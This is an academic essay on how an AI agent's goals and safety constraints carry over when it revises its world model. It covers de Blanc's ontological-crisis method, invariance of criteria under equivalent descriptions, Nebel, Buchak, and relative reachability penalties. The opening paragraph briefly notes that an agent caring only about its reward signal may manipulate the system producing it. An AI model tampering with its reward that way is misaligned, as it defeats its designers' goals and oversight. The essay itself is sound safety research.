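An agent that learns will revise its model of the world, and its goals and constraints still have to apply afterward. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to evaluate its goal. One solution is to define goals in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about a reward signal may manipulate the system that produces it.

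De Blanc instead translates the goal from the old model, $O_0$, to the new one, $O_1$. Both models have finitely many hidden states. When the agent takes action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of what the agent then senses. The translation is a matrix $\varphi$ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

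The translation should depend on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. The map $\varphi$ should be an isomorphism if the models are isomorphic, and nearly one if they are nearly isomorphic. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second map, $\varphi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of $\varphi$.

The two maps should let each model simulate the other, as in a bisimulation. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The combined matrix, $\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi$, should be close to $T_1^x$. The models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense, so $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$. Both conditions also apply in the other direction.

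The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

which is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are equal and grows as $Q$ becomes worse at predicting outcomes drawn from $P$. For two matrices, $D$ is the sum over their columns. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}).$$

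De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and this was the best result of ten runs:

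| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc also notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This works well for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle, where a round trip from cell 3 of the new model returns to cell 3 only 28% of the time.

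The middle cell would matter if the goal had been to stand in cell 2, because cell 2 of the new model would have a utility of 1 and cell 3 about 0.5. Half credit might be a sensible compromise, but if the goal was cell 2 because a charger stood there, the agent should look for the charger. A constraint is harder to translate than a utility. If the rule was never to enter cell 2, it is unclear whether entering cell 3 violates it, because the rule requires a yes-or-no answer and the map gives only a probability.

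In the house example, suppose an agent with the ten-state model wants to be in bay 3 and then adopts the five-state model. If the other states match one to one, the method's best map spreads the garage evenly over the six bays, so being in the garage gets a utility of 1/6. If the agent had wanted to be in any bay, being in the garage would get the full utility of 1. Goals that treat copies alike therefore don't change, while a goal that singles out one copy becomes a weak preference for the whole class.

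De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. It doesn't cover agents that get new sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous models. It also treats uncertainty about which model is correct separately from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. De Blanc suggests it might be better to use a single large model, specify utilities for some of its states and have the agent generalise to the rest. De Blanc also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

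The two corridors are not bisimilar, because the right end is three moves from the left end in one and four in the other. Most real revisions to an agent's model probably also produce a model that is not bisimilar to the old one, so requiring invariance under bisimulation does little by itself to protect a learning agent's constraints. The requirement does prevent a constraint from changing when the agent only represents the same behavior differently. Without it, an agent with a relative reachability penalty could begin to avoid the garden because it had learned to tell six identical parking bays apart.

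### One world described twice, or two worlds

The objections to invariance concern what a model leaves out. Suppose one factory robot has a single stop button and another has six, each with its own wiring. If the model assumes that buttons always work, the six are duplicates and a homomorphism merges them, so an invariant criterion has to treat the robots alike. But engineers install extra buttons because buttons fail. If each button fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that no button works is 10% for the first robot and one in a million for the second. A criterion that counted buttons would favour the second robot even if the model left out these failures.

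In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) identifies a similar problem in the measurement of well-being. In the economist Amartya Sen's framework, a theory ranks alternatives using a list of numbers that represent how good each alternative is for each person. Different numbers can represent the same well-being, much as grams and kilograms can represent the same mass, so the framework requires the same ranking for any two lists that represent the same facts. But if everyone's numbers double, either everyone is twice as well off or someone has halved the unit. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the requirement makes the theory treat a real change as if it were a change of unit.

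Suppose that, under a theory, adding a person to the population is bad if their well-being is below 2, so adding someone at level 1 is bad. If that person's number rises to 3 only because the unit has changed, the threshold should become 6 and adding them should still be bad. If it rises to 3 because they are three times as well off, the threshold should stay at 2 and adding them should no longer be bad. The number is 3 in both cases, so a theory that uses only the numbers gives the same verdict in both. Requiring invariance therefore rules out every threshold except zero. Nebel points out that the requirement excludes theories on which adding lives barely worth living is bad, and some theories that give priority to the worse off.

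Nebel's solution is to define theories on levels of well-being themselves, without numbers. Changing the unit then has no effect, and an invariance condition would only restrict how a theory can respond to real changes. The fact that units are arbitrary can't justify such a restriction. Nebel still thinks a more general principle lies behind these conditions, and that a theory satisfying it is preferable, other things being equal.

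The stop buttons have the same ambiguity. A criterion shouldn't count six buttons if a modeller listed one button six times, but perhaps it should if there are six physical buttons. Since the MDP can be identical in both cases, no formula based on the MDP alone can get both right.

A defender of invariance can reply that the modeller should include the chance of failure, which would make the two robots no longer equivalent. This works for failures that someone has thought of. But spare buttons are there partly to protect against failures that nobody has thought of, and counting buttons is a crude way to include some of that protection in the assessment. No published work on safety criteria seems to defend counting states or actions for this reason.

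### Choosing one description as the right one

One can also accept that a criterion depends on the description and specify which description to use. The philosopher Lara Buchak does this for *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory that allows people to be more cautious than ordinary expected utility theory does. The theory orders the outcomes from worst to best and weights each improvement by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well (Thoma and Weisberg 2017, *Risk writ large*). Buchak's usual example is $r(p)=p^2$.

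Consider a gamble with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3. Its risk-weighted value is

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\times1+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\times1=\tfrac59.$$

If we merge the two worst outcomes into one and give it their own risk-weighted value, which is 1/4, the gamble is worth

$$\tfrac14+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\times\tfrac74=\tfrac49.$$

Buchak accepts this difference and says that the theory applies only to outcomes detailed enough to include everything the agent cares about.

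Thoma and Weisberg give two reasons for preferring the most detailed description: the things people value are detailed outcomes, and a description should include any detail that could change the decision. They also quote a reply by the philosopher Edward McClennen, who argued that evaluation has to stop somewhere and that agents can set their own horizons.

But committing to the most detailed description weakens the original case for the theory, which rests on simple examples. Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the simple description, Buchak's theory gives the same ranking, scoring the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.990. The detailed description adds uncertainty about how well the rest of the person's life will go. Thoma and Weisberg model this with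 a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.2, on a scale where the million is worth 1. The certain million then scores 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory recommends the gamble. They could recover the usual preferences only by assuming implausibly little uncertainty about the rest of life, together with an extreme or very specific attitude to risk.

Defending relative reachability by insisting on the most detailed description of the environment would raise a similar problem, because the penalty's successes on small grids would be weak evidence of how it behaves under a description that lists everything.

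Buchak's theory is also easier to defend than relative reachability in one respect. If we split the outcome worth 1 into two copies, the gamble is still worth 5/9, because moving from one copy to the other is no improvement. Merging outcomes of different value changes the value the theory assigns to a gamble, but splitting an outcome into equally good copies does not. Relative reachability can change even after such a split, so its defender would have to explain why the right description distinguishes bays that nobody has any reason to distinguish.

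### What an encoding can know

A more modest objection is that an encoding may contain useful knowledge. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, emphasises that people construct small worlds. On this view, an expected utility calculation is an argument that compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. The choice of states is then part of the argument. If a warehouse manager's model has forty kinds of shelf and one kind of floor, shelves probably matter more to the manager's work. A penalty that counts states uses this information, while merging states discards it unless the manager has also supplied labels.

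But the manager may have separated forty kinds of shelf only because an old database had a field for shelf colour. A formula that counts states gives these accidental distinctions as much influence as those based on the manager's expertise. The designer can do better by asking why the distinctions are there and recording the useful ones as labels or weights.

This doesn't help if people haven't yet worked out what they care about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. It also shows that refinement tends to turn two-player zero-sum games into games in which both players can gain. This supports a worry about merging states too early, though the paper isn't about merging. A designer who merges all the states that today's labels don't distinguish is relying on values that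 people may later refine.

Suppose a robot has to shred one of two boxes of old papers, and no label distinguishes them. There is a 20% chance that the owner, on reflection, would realise the first box contains an irreplaceable record worth 1. A robot that treats the boxes as copies picks one at random, for an expected loss of 0.1. Asking the owner to look through the boxes first would lose only 0.03 and prevent the larger loss. But in a model that merges the boxes, there is nothing to find out, so asking loses 0.03 for no benefit.

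Under an invariant criterion, the robot can still keep a detailed model of which box is which, calculate penalties for whole classes, and divide the classes again when someone adds a label. This protects boxes that still exist, but not one that the robot has already shredded. To protect a box before anyone labels it, the designer has to allow for labels that people may adopt later, for example by including the 20% chance that the first box is special. The boxes are then no longer copies, so an invariant criterion can distinguish them without counting states. But as Armstrong argued about the bucket of water, almost anything might turn out to matter to someone, so the designer still has to decide which possible labels to take seriously.

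### Are carried-along inputs too permissive?

One compromise is to require invariance only after translating a criterion's extra inputs. Write the criterion as $F(M,x)$, where $M$ is the MDP and $x$ contains the extra inputs. The requirement is then

$$F(M,x)=F(M',x')$$

whenever $M$ and $M'$ are equivalent and the equivalence translates $x$ into $x'$. This deals with the stop buttons, because a designer can supply the number of physical buttons as an input. It also deals with the threshold for well-being, which changes from 2 to 6 along with the unit. Michael Morreau and John Weymark, whose work Nebel discusses, propose something similar in welfare theory by pairing each utility function with a scale that specifies what its numbers mean.

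Nobody in AI safety seems to have defended this compromise as a general rule, but several proposals fit it. One is Krakovna's coarsest description that respects people's true rewards. Another is a distribution over goals that a designer fixes once and carries over, which is one way around Halpern and Koller's impossibility result.

The obvious objection is that the compromise is too weak, since any criterion can pass. However strongly a criterion $C$ depends on the description, we can choose a preferred description $M_0$ and define $F(M,M_0)=C(M_0)$. Rewriting $M$ leaves $M_0$ unchanged, so the verdict stays the same. In the house example, a designer needs to supply only a set of weights, not a whole description, to reproduce the penalties from the ten-state version in every equivalent description.

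| Weights carried along | Penalty, left door | Penalty, right door |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 for each of the fork, the two halls, the garden and the garage | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| 6/10 for the garage and 1/10 for each of the others | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Both rows satisfy the requirement, although the second merely turns the number of bays into a weight. Nebel makes a similar complaint about welfare theorists who avoid strict invariance conditions by adding "norms", such as a rule that zero must represent a neutral life. It isn't clear how adding a norm differs from assuming that well-being is measurable on a more informative scale, or what justifies considering only the lists of numbers that satisfy the norm.

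The best reply is that a designer has to state the inputs and justify them. To get the second row, the designer must say that the garage matters six times as much as the garden. The designer could justify this by saying that six families park there, but not by saying that the drawing has six rectangles. This requirement also closes the regulator's loophole. If the regulator has approved equal weights for the five places, listing 57 bays leaves the right door's penalty at 3/5, and the developer can lower it only by asking for different weights.

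A safety criterion can be invariant and have explicit inputs without helping a designer decide which policies are safe. For example, a designer could list every permitted policy and define a policy as safe if it is on the list. This criterion is invariant if the list is translated along with the environment, but it doesn't help the designer decide what belongs on the list. The label "off" is a smaller input that lets one rule about shutdown apply to every policy in any environment where someone can tell whether the agent is off.

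Nebel's distinction between real and representational change suggests also testing whether someone could check an input without having seen the model. The number of physical stop buttons passes this test, and the number of ways the software can record "off" fails it. Passing is not enough, because the number of air molecules in the garage could in principle be checked too, and no sensible penalty for parking there should depend on it. The input also has to be relevant to something people care about, and equivalence between models can't establish that.

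The compromise is hardest to apply to an agent that revises its own model, because there may be nobody to translate the inputs. The agent then needs a rule for translating them, which is another input the designer has to justify. In de Blanc's method, for example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite if a translation rules out something that can happen, so the search avoids confident errors almost regardless of how much accuracy it loses elsewhere. A designer who chose a different measure could get a different translation, and therefore a different constraint, from the same two models.
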